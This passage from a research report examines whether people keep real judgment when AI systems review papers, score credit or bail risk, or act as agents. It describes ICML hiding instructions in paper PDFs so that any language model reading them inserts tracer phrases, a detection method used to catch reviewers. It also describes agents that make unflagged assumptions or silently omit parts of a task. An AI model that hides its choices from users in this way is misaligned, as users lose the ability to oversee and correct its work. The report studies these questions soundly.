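At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), Thakkar and colleagues had an AI system comment on people's reviews rather than review the papers. The system read each review about an hour after the reviewer posted it. It could ask the reviewer to make a vague criticism specific, point to a passage in the paper that answered the reviewer's question, or suggest rewording an unprofessional remark. The researchers designed it to improve the reviewer's existing points without adding new ones, and did not show it the scores. Only the reviewer and the conference's programme chairs saw its comments, and the reviewer could ignore them.

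The researchers randomly divided papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive feedback. This gave 22,467 reviews selected for feedback and 22,364 in the control group.

| | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who revised their text | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Average change in length | +7 words | +21 words |
| Changed a score before authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
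| Changed a score after authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The 26.6% figure excludes 3,521 selected reviews that received no comments, mostly because the system found nothing to improve. Even if reviewers revised none of those, they revised 22.4% of all the selected reviews, so the feedback raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

The revised reviews seem to have been better. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs, although the sample included only reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions.

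Scores and acceptance decisions changed much less than the text of the reviews. Slightly more reviewers in the feedback group changed a score, but neither the average change in scores nor the acceptance rate differed significantly between the groups. With roughly 3,900 papers in one group and 7,700 in the other, the data are compatible with anything from no effect on acceptance to a rise of about 3 percentage points.

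A model can still write part of a review under this arrangement. One reviewer had criticised a paper for testing its method only on classification. The model suggested two questions for the authors as an example of a more useful comment, and the reviewer added both to the review word for word.

The ICLR system protected reviewers' independence better than an AI review shown early would have, because each reviewer had chosen a score before reading any AI comment. But it was less useful for catching mistakes. If a reviewer overlooked a broken proof, the system was not supposed to mention it. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* describes a similar tool in computational linguistics that also offers only suggestions on reviews people have written.

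### What reviewers may ask a chatbot

Conferences also have to decide what reviewers may do with language models on their own. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, group the rules for 2025 and 2026 into four kinds:

- **No use at all.** The computer vision conferences CVPR and ECCV took this position in 2026.
- **Language editing only.** *Nature*, *PNAS* and the human-computer interaction conference CHI allow help with grammar and clarity.
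- **Editing and background help.** NeurIPS let reviewers use a model to understand concepts, and ACL Rolling Review permits tools that help check proofs.
- **Few fixed limits, but disclosure.** ICLR and the language modelling conference COLM required reviewers to report any use in 2026 and held them responsible for the result.

Conference rules for 2027 still differ. The *Reviewer Guidelines* for AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, allow proofreading but forbid AI-generated evaluations and scores. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* for QIP, a quantum information conference, lets reviewers rely on AI analysis if they disclose it, verify it and reach their own judgment. Among funders, the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers in 2023 from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques, citing confidentiality.

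The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies on language models in reviewing. One banned them entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to identify strengths and weaknesses, suggest key points or draft the review. ICML treated finding weaknesses as part of the judgment reserved for humans, whereas AAAI gave that task to the model and reserved only the score and recommendation.

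### How often reviewers break the rules

In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues after ICML 2026, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban on language models admitted to using one. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. Many blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what the rules allowed.

To catch violations, ICML also hid instructions in the PDFs of papers under the ban, telling any language model that read them to include two particular phrases in its output. The phrases turned up in about 1.5% of some 53,000 reviews, and ICML rejected 497 papers by reviewers it caught this way. This worked only if a reviewer gave the PDF to a model and kept both phrases in the review, so it missed most other uses.

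Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, gave a much higher estimate of rule-breaking than the survey. Among reviewers randomly assigned to a policy, it classified 48% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. That would mean about half of the reviews under the ban contained AI text. But detectors often misclassify people's polished writing as AI-written, while the survey excluded reviewers whom ICML had caught and overrepresented its best ones. The true rate probably lies between the two estimates.

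Kim and colleagues also used the random assignment to test whether the policies affected papers' chances. They moved 1,686 papers from the permissive policy to the ban and compared them with 15,191 that stayed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy. The acceptance rates were 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer.

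These results are reassuring about the policy but don't rule out anchoring. If a chatbot's opinions raised some papers' scores and lowered others', the average could stay the same while different papers were accepted. The policies also changed behaviour only partly. In a comparison of reviews of the same papers, the statistical interval included average differences of up to 0.07 points between the policies. If only the 13% of reviewers implied by Pangram's figures changed how they worked, their scores could have shifted by about half a point on average without the trial detecting it.

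### A list of weaknesses can imply a verdict

Leaving out the score removes the most obvious anchor, but a review can still recommend rejection through its comments. Suppose an AI review lists two strengths, "clear writing" and "a relevant topic", and nine weaknesses, beginning with a gap in the main proof. A senior member could easily guess the score. The furniture shop's drafted paragraph implied a payment in the same way.

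AAAI's line between factual review and subjective judgment is also hard to draw in practice. One stage of its system assessed how novel and competitive each paper was compared with published work. Even listing true statements requires choosing what to include and what to put first. AI reviews tended to overemphasise minor issues, so a reader who counted weaknesses could underrate a good paper. A reader who had seen many AI reviews might learn to discount long lists of weaknesses, but could then overlook a serious flaw. A list that looks complete may also narrow what people check, and 49.4% of committee members thought the AI had missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught.

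A conference can keep AI scores out of its own system, but a reviewer who wants one can easily get it by pasting the paper, or the AI's list of weaknesses, into another chatbot. ICML's survey suggests that some would. Under the permissive policy, 14.8% of reviewers had used a model to identify strengths or weaknesses, although the policy forbade it. One respondent admitted being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment."

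Some organisers keep the AI's comments out of the decision entirely. For 2026 papers, NeurIPS offered authors AI feedback that reviewers and chairs could not see. This helps authors improve their papers without anchoring the committee, but it doesn't help an overworked reviewer find a mistake.

Withholding AI reviews from the committee may do more harm as models improve. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts, which editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. The paper also cites a comparison of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. A better review doesn't necessarily come with a better verdict on which papers to publish, but a conference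 that hides a good list of errors from its committee will probably accept more papers that contain them.

### What a test of anchoring would need

*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) calls for trials in real conferences that measure anchoring, workload and how committees resolve disagreements. NeurIPS has designed an experiment for 2026 that is a useful starting point. For each paper, it randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work alone, with a language model they can use freely, or with one that provides more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from, and the organisers record every conversation with the model.

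The recordings could show whether reviewers' scores agree with the model's opinions. To tell whether the model influenced those scores, researchers would also need each reviewer's score from before the conversation. The published plan doesn't mention collecting these earlier scores.

For a design like AAAI's, the senior members matter most. Organisers could have the model record an accept-or-reject verdict on every paper and hide it from everyone. Half of the senior members would make their recommendations after reading the AI review, and the other half without reading it. If those who read it agreed with the hidden verdict more often, then either the review conveyed more than a neutral list of facts or the facts themselves persuaded them.

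To separate the effect of an AI review's findings from the effect of their presentation, researchers could write two AI reviews of the same paper with identical findings, one leading with the strengths and the other with the weaknesses. Any difference in reviewers' recommendations would then come from the presentation. Testing this on live submissions would be unfair to authors, so researchers should use papers that have already been accepted or rejected. Some should contain planted errors, to measure what reviewers miss when they don't see the AI's list. Researchers should also check whether reviewers raise the same criticisms as each other more often after reading the AI review, since a committee's criticisms can become less varied even if its average score doesn't change.

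The comparison with a hidden verdict wouldn't need an especially large conference. If senior members agreed with the model on 60% of papers without its review and 65% with it, about 1,500 papers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice, somewhat more papers would be needed, because each senior member handles several and may be consistently strict or lenient.

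## When a risk score or credit score counts as the decision

AAAI could leave the score out of its AI reviews, but some official tools produce little except a score. A bank receives a number for how likely an applicant is to repay a loan, and a judge receives one for how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Officially, a person still makes the final decision in both cases. Lawyers and statisticians have different ways to check whether that is true in practice. A court looks at how strongly the outcome depends on the score and whether anybody with authority reviewed it. A statistician hides the score in randomly chosen cases and counts how many decisions change.

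### A refused loan and Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies under three conditions:

- There is a decision about a person.
- The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about someone.
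- The decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, as an automatic refusal of credit does.

Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Safeguards then apply, usually including the right to have a human step in and to contest the result.

A company could try to avoid all this by having an employee approve whatever the computer suggests. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), where two companies shared the work. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores and sends them to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman, "OQ" in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly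 how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers make the actual decisions.

The CJEU rejected SCHUFA's argument that its score only prepares the bank's decision and that Article 22 therefore doesn't apply to SCHUFA. The court reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in the law. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. SCHUFA would not have to give OQ that information, because it would have made no decision. The bank might have to, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score, so it couldn't.

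The judges therefore read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated, so the second condition was easy to meet. For the third, they relied on the German court that had referred the case, which found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. They concluded that producing the score counts as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

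The ruling doesn't ban credit scores, but they now need to fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22. Michalsons, a law firm, notes that the case went back to the German court so it could decide whether a national exemption covers them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links breaking Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court took the referring court's description of lenders as given. "Draws strongly" means that the score influences the decision, but refusing nearly everyone with a low score shows only that the decisions match the scores. A loan officer who read every file closely might refuse almost the same people. Still, OQ needed an explanation of the score whether or not a loan officer had thought hard about it, and the ruling makes it possible to get one. The ruling is less helpful when a lender refuses, say,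 60% of applicants with low scores, because the court set no threshold.

### What the AI Act asks of designers

While the GDPR gives rights to the person a decision affects, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about the person who is supposed to oversee the system. It requires the makers of high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case.

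Article 14 mentions automation bias by name but makes only a modest demand. The design has to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, particularly when the system recommends decisions for people to make. Warnings didn't reduce the influence of one-sided writing assistants, and a course on AI didn't stop ChatGPT's errors from misleading doctors. An override button also does little for someone who sees no reason to press it. A screen that displays the score first, with a warning and an override button underneath, could probably satisfy much of Article 14 while still anchoring its users' judgments to the score.

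The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Both will normally know that the system has proposed a match, so neither person's judgment is independent of the system.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for listed high-risk uses such as credit scoring start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. Only one had been published by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments mainly delayed the rules and changed little of their substance.

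### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK inherited Article 22 and later rewrote it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. For most personal data, such decisions no longer need a special exception. The organisation must instead tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide a human review if they ask. The old kind of restriction still applies to sensitive data such as health records.

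Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, dates these safeguards to 5 February 2026 and points out that they don't reach decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the result. So a great deal depends on the word "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, sets out a test in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

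- review the decision at a point where the review can affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the authority and discretion to change it;
- understand how the system works and where it fails;
- take the relevant facts into account.

All of this has to happen for every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough, and the organisation should keep a record of what the person did. The guidance is a draft, and in November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

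The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, illustrates the test with two examples. In the first, a hiring tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but reads the green applications properly and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, although a person clicked on each one. In the second, a recruiter looks through every candidate's score, answers and CV before deciding, which the ICO counts as meaningful involvement.

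Counting overrides across the whole process can hide rejections that no person reviewed. Suppose 100 people apply, and the manager carefully rejects 15 of the 30 green candidates but approves the tool's rejection of all 40 red ones without reading their applications. The report would show many overrides, but none would have helped a red candidate.

The recruiter in the second example may still be anchored. The test is whether a trained person with authority considered the facts. The farm analysts would have met most of it, yet they usually went along with the view their agent favored. The ICO's criteria don't require the reviewer to form a view before seeing the score.

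UK and EU law could therefore treat the same loan refusal differently. If an officer studies each file but nearly always refuses applicants with low scores, the EU court's reasoning treats the score itself as a decision. In the UK, the officer's review might mean that the safeguards don't apply to the refusal. This isn't certain, because the ICO also gives "decision" a broad meaning. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives the example of an insurer that scores drivers from their social media posts. It classes the score as profiling and the premium based on it as the automated decision. But the insurer does both, so the example doesn't involve the gap in protection that can arise when one company, such as SCHUFA, produces the score and a bank decides on the loan.

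The Act sets a much lower bar for human involvement in the intelligence services' decisions. These decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. Under that wording, a decision would apparently not be entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never did.

### Judges who did and didn't see a risk score

A legal test has to rely on what people did when they had the score. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) also observed what happened without it, using a randomized trial in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial took place at the hearing where a judge decides whether to release someone who has just been arrested. The judge can accept a signature bond (a signed promise to return to court) or demand cash bail.

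The score was the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use. It rates defendants from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new offence, and flags a risk of violence. It uses age and criminal history, but not race or gender. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation, based partly on how much risk the county will tolerate. The judge therefore receives a prediction and a value judgment combined in one line.

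Court staff calculated the score for every defendant, but the judge got a printout with the score and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Clerks numbered the cases in order of arrival, and prosecutors couldn't see the next number, so nobody could steer a case into one group. The early results cover 1,891 defendants.

Judges granted 705 signature bonds in the 943 cases without the risk score printout and 705 in the 948 cases with it, so the total shows no effect of the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) also compared the decisions with the recommendations, including those the judge never saw. Its counts give the following rates of cash bail.

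| Recommendation | Cash bail, judge didn't see it | Cash bail, judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges became more lenient where the score-based recommendation was leniency and harsher where it was cash bail, and the two shifts cancelled out. Imai and colleagues also report suggestive evidence that the score made decisions milder for women and stricter for men rated as risky.

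Judges agreed with the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they couldn't see it and 75.5% when they could. The formula from the labelling example, $a + s(1-a)$, gives the share of would-be disagreements that the recommendation settled:

$$s = \frac{0.755 - 0.699}{1 - 0.699} \approx 0.19$$

So the judges deferred in about a fifth of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The 5.6-point increase behind this estimate has a standard error of 2.0, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 32%.

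The effect might be larger in a court where some judges never see the score. In Dane County the same judges handled cases with and without it. A judge who has read hundreds of printouts can probably guess a missing score, which would make the two groups of cases look more alike. Judges also heard from lawyers and read a police account of the arrest, so the score was only part of their information.

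*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, covering 9,855 cases in Utah, where judges decided from a paper file with no hearing. The judges were much stricter than the score. They set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases without the score and in 46.1% with it. The score changed about as many decisions as in Wisconsin, but an auditor who saw only the 46.1% figure would conclude that Utah's judges ignored it.

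### Did the score make judges more accurate?

A judge can make a mistake by releasing someone who then commits a crime, or by demanding bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble. Researchers can count only the first kind of mistake, because nobody knows what a person would have done on a signature bond if the judge never offered one.

Ben-Michael and colleagues get around this with the random assignment. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If judges with the score release one percentage point more of these people, they must be demanding needless bail from one point fewer. Let $b$ be the share of all defendants whom the judge released and who then offended, and $g$ the share whom the judge released and who did not. Then

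$$\text{change in error rate} = (b_{\text{with}} - b_{\text{without}}) - (g_{\text{with}} - g_{\text{without}})$$

In the counts for new offences, $b$ was 22.4% without the score and 21.3% with it, and $g$ was 52.4% without it and 53.1% with it. The error rate was therefore about 1.7 points lower with the score. With fewer than 2,000 cases, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so this is not evidence of an improvement. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant gain for missed court dates or violent offences either. The trial can't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

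If the judges had handed the decision over completely and followed the score's recommendation every time, they would have made significantly more errors on missed court dates and violent crime than they did, largely by imposing bail on people who didn't need it. Their disagreement with the score in a quarter of cases was therefore useful. However, this comparison counts a needless bail and a new offence as equally bad. A county that cared much more about preventing crime might rank the judges and the score differently.

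### A small effect overall, and a strong anchor

Hiding a score measures what the score adds, but not how far people would follow a wrong one. Two online experiments with COMPAS, another American risk score, show how much the answers can differ.

In the first experiment, 225 people read short profiles of real defendants from Florida and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. A third saw only the profile and were right 54.2% of the time. Another third also saw the COMPAS score and were right 51.0% of the time. The rest saw the score with a warning about possible racial bias, modelled on wording that Wisconsin's supreme court had recommended, and were right 53.5% of the time. Neither the score nor the warning made a significant difference to accuracy. COMPAS alone would have been right 65.0% of the time, so most people would have been more accurate if they had followed it.

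The score did influence people's ratings in the second experiment, although the result above makes it look as if they paid it little attention. This experiment lowered the score by up to three points for one group and raised it by up to three for another, on a ten-point scale. When the groups gave their own ratings of the same defendants, the first averaged 3.88 and the second 5.96. On average, ratings moved about 57% as far as the scores did, a larger effect than the wheel of fortune had.

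The two results are consistent if the genuine score was often close to what people would have said anyway. Showing it would then change few answers, and its influence would be visible only when the score was false. The farm trial, which assigned preferences at random, resembled the second experiment. The Wisconsin trial resembled the first, so its figure of one fifth may understate how often judges would follow a wrong score. Giving judges false scores to test this would be unethical. But the online participants were amateurs with nothing at stake, much like the people who judged invented defendants in Agudo's experiments. Judges with a police report and two lawyers in the room may well be harder to influence.

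A software fault allowed a fairer test at a hotline for reports of child abuse, where call workers used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. The fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that decisions moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but workers followed the score shown less often when it was wrong. They presumably noticed that it didn't fit what the caller had told them. Workers who approved everything would have followed wrong scores as often as right ones.

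### Can an agreement rate prove a rubber stamp?

Regulators treat constant agreement with a system as a warning sign. The Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises early ICO advice that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its output, because their decisions might count as solely automated. The second condition matters because agreement alone is weak evidence that a reviewer didn't assess the output.

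Suppose a loan officer judges 80% of applications correctly and a credit score is right on 95%, with unrelated mistakes. Working separately, they agree on 77% of applications. When they disagree, the score is right about 83% of the time. An officer who knows this and has no further information should defer to the score in nearly every disagreement, so her final decisions will almost always match it. Her record will then look nearly the same as that of a colleague who accepts the score without opening the applications.

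If she has further information, such as a letter explaining a missed payment, she should sometimes overrule the score, and a 100% agreement rate is suspicious. Even then, the useful evidence is which cases she overrules. Overrides that cluster where the score is wrong, as they did on the hotline, are good evidence of judgment. A fixed quota of overrides would make a bank's record look better but its decisions worse.

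As with labels, the bank gets better evidence if the officer decides a subset of cases without seeing the score. If she agrees with the score 77% of the time when it is hidden and 99% of the time when it is visible, seeing it removes nearly all of her disagreements. The bank would then know how much the score influences her, but not whether that influence is justified. To judge that, it needs to know who repaid. As with bail, that information is missing for refused applicants, who never get the chance to repay.

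If an officer rightly follows the score every time, it is hard to say what her review adds to accuracy. The ICO lets employers in this position either arrange a real review of every candidate or accept that the tool decides and provide the legal safeguards. The second option is at least honest, and an applicant who can demand an explanation may be better off than one who gets only a signed refusal. It wouldn't suit bail decisions, because the hearing exists so that a judge can use her authority to weigh the defendant's freedom against other people's safety.

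### When only disagreement needs a reason

The effort required to overrule a score also affects how often people do it. New Jersey's bail reform law, in force since 2017, has a provision that applies when a judge's release order goes against the risk assessment's recommendation. The judge must explain why in the order. The provision doesn't require an explanation when the order follows the recommendation.

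There are good arguments for requiring judges to give written reasons when they depart from a risk score. A defendant can see why the judge demanded more than the assessment suggested, and the reasons may reveal where the score regularly fails. Having to write them can also discourage arbitrary departures, which matters if judges are harsher towards some groups than the evidence justifies.

But the rule makes disagreeing with the score more work than accepting it. Suppose a judge has forty cases in a day, would disagree with the score in 30% of them, and needs three minutes to write each explanation. Explaining those disagreements would take 36 minutes, all of which the judge could save by accepting the scores. Beck's annotators also rejected fewer figures when they had to type a correction for each rejection. A judge may also worry about how a written explanation for departing from the score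 will look if the defendant commits a crime the following week. In the same 2019 advice, the ICO said that reviewers should feel confident nobody will penalise them for overriding a system, and requiring explanations only for overrides works against that confidence.

Agudo and colleagues propose sending disagreements to a second person to audit. This could create the same imbalance if the first official has to prepare the case for the auditor, because agreeing would again be the quickest way to finish.

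Asking for a reason every time would make agreeing with the score take as much effort as disagreeing, but a judge who agrees could copy the factors from the printout, the way many of the farm analysts repeated their agent's arguments. Asking for one or two sentences before the recommendation appears would probably work better. The judge would then write the same amount whatever the score was, and the court would have a record of what the judge thought before seeing the score. The Wisconsin and Utah trials varied only whether the judge received the score, so neither measured the effect of the paperwork.

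## How agent interfaces present decisions to people

Each printout in the Wisconsin courts related to a single decision, but an AI agent that writes software or analyses data makes dozens of decisions within minutes. Its designers have to choose which decisions to show the user, when to show them, and whether to include the agent's own answer.

### Which decisions people keep

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the user or Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution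 decisions.

A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions by Claude. Experts' prompts led to about 12 actions and novices' to about five, so the people who know most about a task also let the agent work longer between check-ins.

The 70% may overstate how much planning users do independently, because a "yes" to Claude's proposal is as hard to interpret in a transcript as in an approval log. Execution decisions can also involve judgment. Suppose an agent compares two delivery firms and leaves out every delivery without a recorded arrival time. This seemingly routine data cleaning favours a firm whose drivers forget to record late arrivals.

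Scientists seem to divide the work in a similar way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. They often asked the model what to investigate when exploring research directions, but when developing a specific question they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. A scientist can therefore write the final question after choosing its subject from the model's suggestions.

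For *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) interviewed 17 scientists about what they would hand over to agents. Many welcomed help with processing data, writing code and documenting procedures. They also wanted to know which sources an agent had left out and whether it had followed the method they asked for. An early-career biologist limited their own AI use while learning skills to teach future students. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that the interviews found no single boundary for acceptable use across tasks. A fixed list of decisions reserved for people would therefore suit some fields badly. The interviews also record only where scientists say they would draw the line, and they may draw it elsewhere under a deadline.

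### Permission to act is not a judgment about what is wanted

Agents stop either to ask permission ("May I send this email?") or to ask what the user wants ("Which deliveries should count as late?"). Asking permission protects the user from actions that are harmful or hard to undo. But a shop owner who approves an email to a delivery firm about late deliveries may never have thought about the definition of lateness it relies on.

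Requests for permission are easier to build into software than requests for judgment, because designers can list risky actions such as payments and deletions in advance. Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent, requires approval before an irreversible action. Designers can't list every judgment call in advance, so the agent has to recognise each one as it works.

Agents aren't yet good at choosing what to ask users. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, 23% were about no requirement at all, and only 24% were about something the user had left out.

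Developers also have reasons to discourage questions. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's rule that its models should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. Trivial questions waste the user's time, so the model may do better to state an assumption that the user can correct. It should usually attempt the task unless a mistake would be too serious or the request is too unclear. This is sensible when facts are missing but works less well for judgment calls, where no assumption is clearly wrong, so a model that follows the rule will tend to pick one and carry on.

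What the agent reports then determines whether the user learns of the choice. *AgentHabit* (2026) classifies how agents respond when they lack necessary information. They may ask and wait, ask while continuing, state an assumption, make an assumption without flagging it, or leave out the affected part without explanation. An agent that makes an unflagged assumption hides the decision from the user instead of pre-drafting an answer for them to approve.

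### One decision in four designs

Suppose the owner of the furniture shop asks an agent which of two delivery firms to drop. Northway was late with 8% of its deliveries and damaged 1%. Swift was late with 4% and damaged 6%. The choice depends on how much a broken table matters compared with a late one, which is for the owner to judge. If only lateness matters, Northway is worse. If late and damaged deliveries count equally, and no delivery was both, Swift is worse, with problems in 10% of its deliveries compared with Northway's 9%.

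**The agent presents a finished plan for approval.** It looks through the records and writes five steps, the third of which is "compare the share of late deliveries". The owner skims the plan, finds it sensible and clicks Approve. She has now approved the choice of measure, but the plan didn't mark it as a choice, so she has to notice for herself that it leaves out damage. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes Claude Code as following a plan-oriented workflow of this kind.

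An agent can present a decision as a question with a recommended option. For example, it stops to ask the owner how to measure reliability and offers "late deliveries (recommended)", "late or damaged deliveries" and "customer ratings". The owner then knows she has a decision to make, and seeing the list reminds her to consider damage. But she also sees which option the agent prefers before she has formed a view. Unless the agent gives a reason, she learns nothing else from the word "recommended".

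The agent can ask a neutral question before it proposes anything, such as "What would make you stop using a delivery firm?" The owner types, "Broken furniture. Customers forgive a late sofa." The agent then plans an analysis that gives damage more weight. Her priorities shape the work from the start, but typing an answer takes more thought than clicking a button, and she may forget something she cares about. After she answers, the agent could show her an unranked list of possible concerns to catch omissions, though the list wouldn't be perfectly neutral because the agent would have chosen what to put on it.

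**A finished result with its choices shown.** The agent completes the analysis without stopping. It reports that Northway is worse on lateness, and that Swift would be worse if damage counted too. The owner can see that her judgment changes the answer, which an agent usually can't show her before doing the work. But Northway is already the default answer, and she may find a cancellation letter already drafted. This design is also unsuitable if the agent has already cancelled the contract.

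The differences between these designs would be easiest to see across many users. *Morae* (2025) tested an agent that pauses for the user's choices, and used entropy to measure how varied those choices were. With two options, entropy is one bit if users split evenly and zero if they all choose the same one. If nearly everyone accepted a recommended option, entropy would be close to zero. High entropy doesn't prove that users thought carefully, since random clicking also produces it.

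### When a reasonable process hides a wrong answer

Many agents give users a trace, a record of the agent's steps and the reasons for them. A user could in principle find every hidden choice there. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 participants.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks such as working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and read the trace. They still ended up with a wrong answer in ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task. Many found the trace long and repetitive. One participant believed from a log entry that the shopping basket held three items, when it held only two.

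The second study compared three shorter presentations of finished work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that set out the task's specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often justified it by calling the agent's process "reasonable". A sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence that the agent carried out each step properly, and even weaker evidence that it made the choices the user would have made.

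For the third study, the researchers built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were considerably more confident that the agent was right (0.85 standard deviations). With 12 participants, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that a list of assumptions can make people feel they have checked the work.

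Such a list also leaves the reader to think of the alternatives. "Reliability means punctual delivery" reads like a definition, and the owner is more likely to question it if she also sees that counting damage would change which firm she drops.

### One analysis or several

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, November 2026) tests a display of that kind. It gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The agent finds a price on the aquarium's website that meets every condition in the request, but it wrongly assumes that all the children live in the state. The teacher checks the price against the site, buys the tickets and has to pay a surcharge at the door.

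A path map shows the routes the agent could have taken at such points and the result of each. The researchers tested a path map for data analysis with 48 people who knew some statistics but weren't experts. Each participant considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether group size affects which capuchin monkeys win fights. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses, with results ranging from positive to negative.

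The experiment went as follows:

1. Participants recorded their prior belief by placing a line at the most likely relationship and setting a range of plausible alternatives around it.
2. For one question, they saw a single analysis, which was always the one with the lowest or the highest result.
3. For the other question, they saw several analyses side by side, with the choices behind each. Half of the participants saw all nine, and half saw the lowest, the middle and the highest.
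4. With the results hidden again, they recorded their belief a second time and rated their mental effort.

The researchers used weight of advice to measure how far people moved towards an extreme result. The table shows how participants' answers changed when they saw several analyses instead of one.

| Measure | Change with several analyses | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice on an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.41 to −0.15 |
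| Distance from the middle result, in standard deviations | −0.95 | −1.78 to −0.10 |
| Width of the plausible range, as a share of the scale | +0.02 | −0.02 to +0.05 |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds | 103 to 173 |
| Effort due to the task's complexity (1–9) | +0.67 | 0.24 to 1.09 |
| Effort due to the presentation (1–9) | +0.41 | 0.01 to 0.80 |
| Useful effort spent on learning (1–9) | +0.18 | −0.15 to +0.51 |

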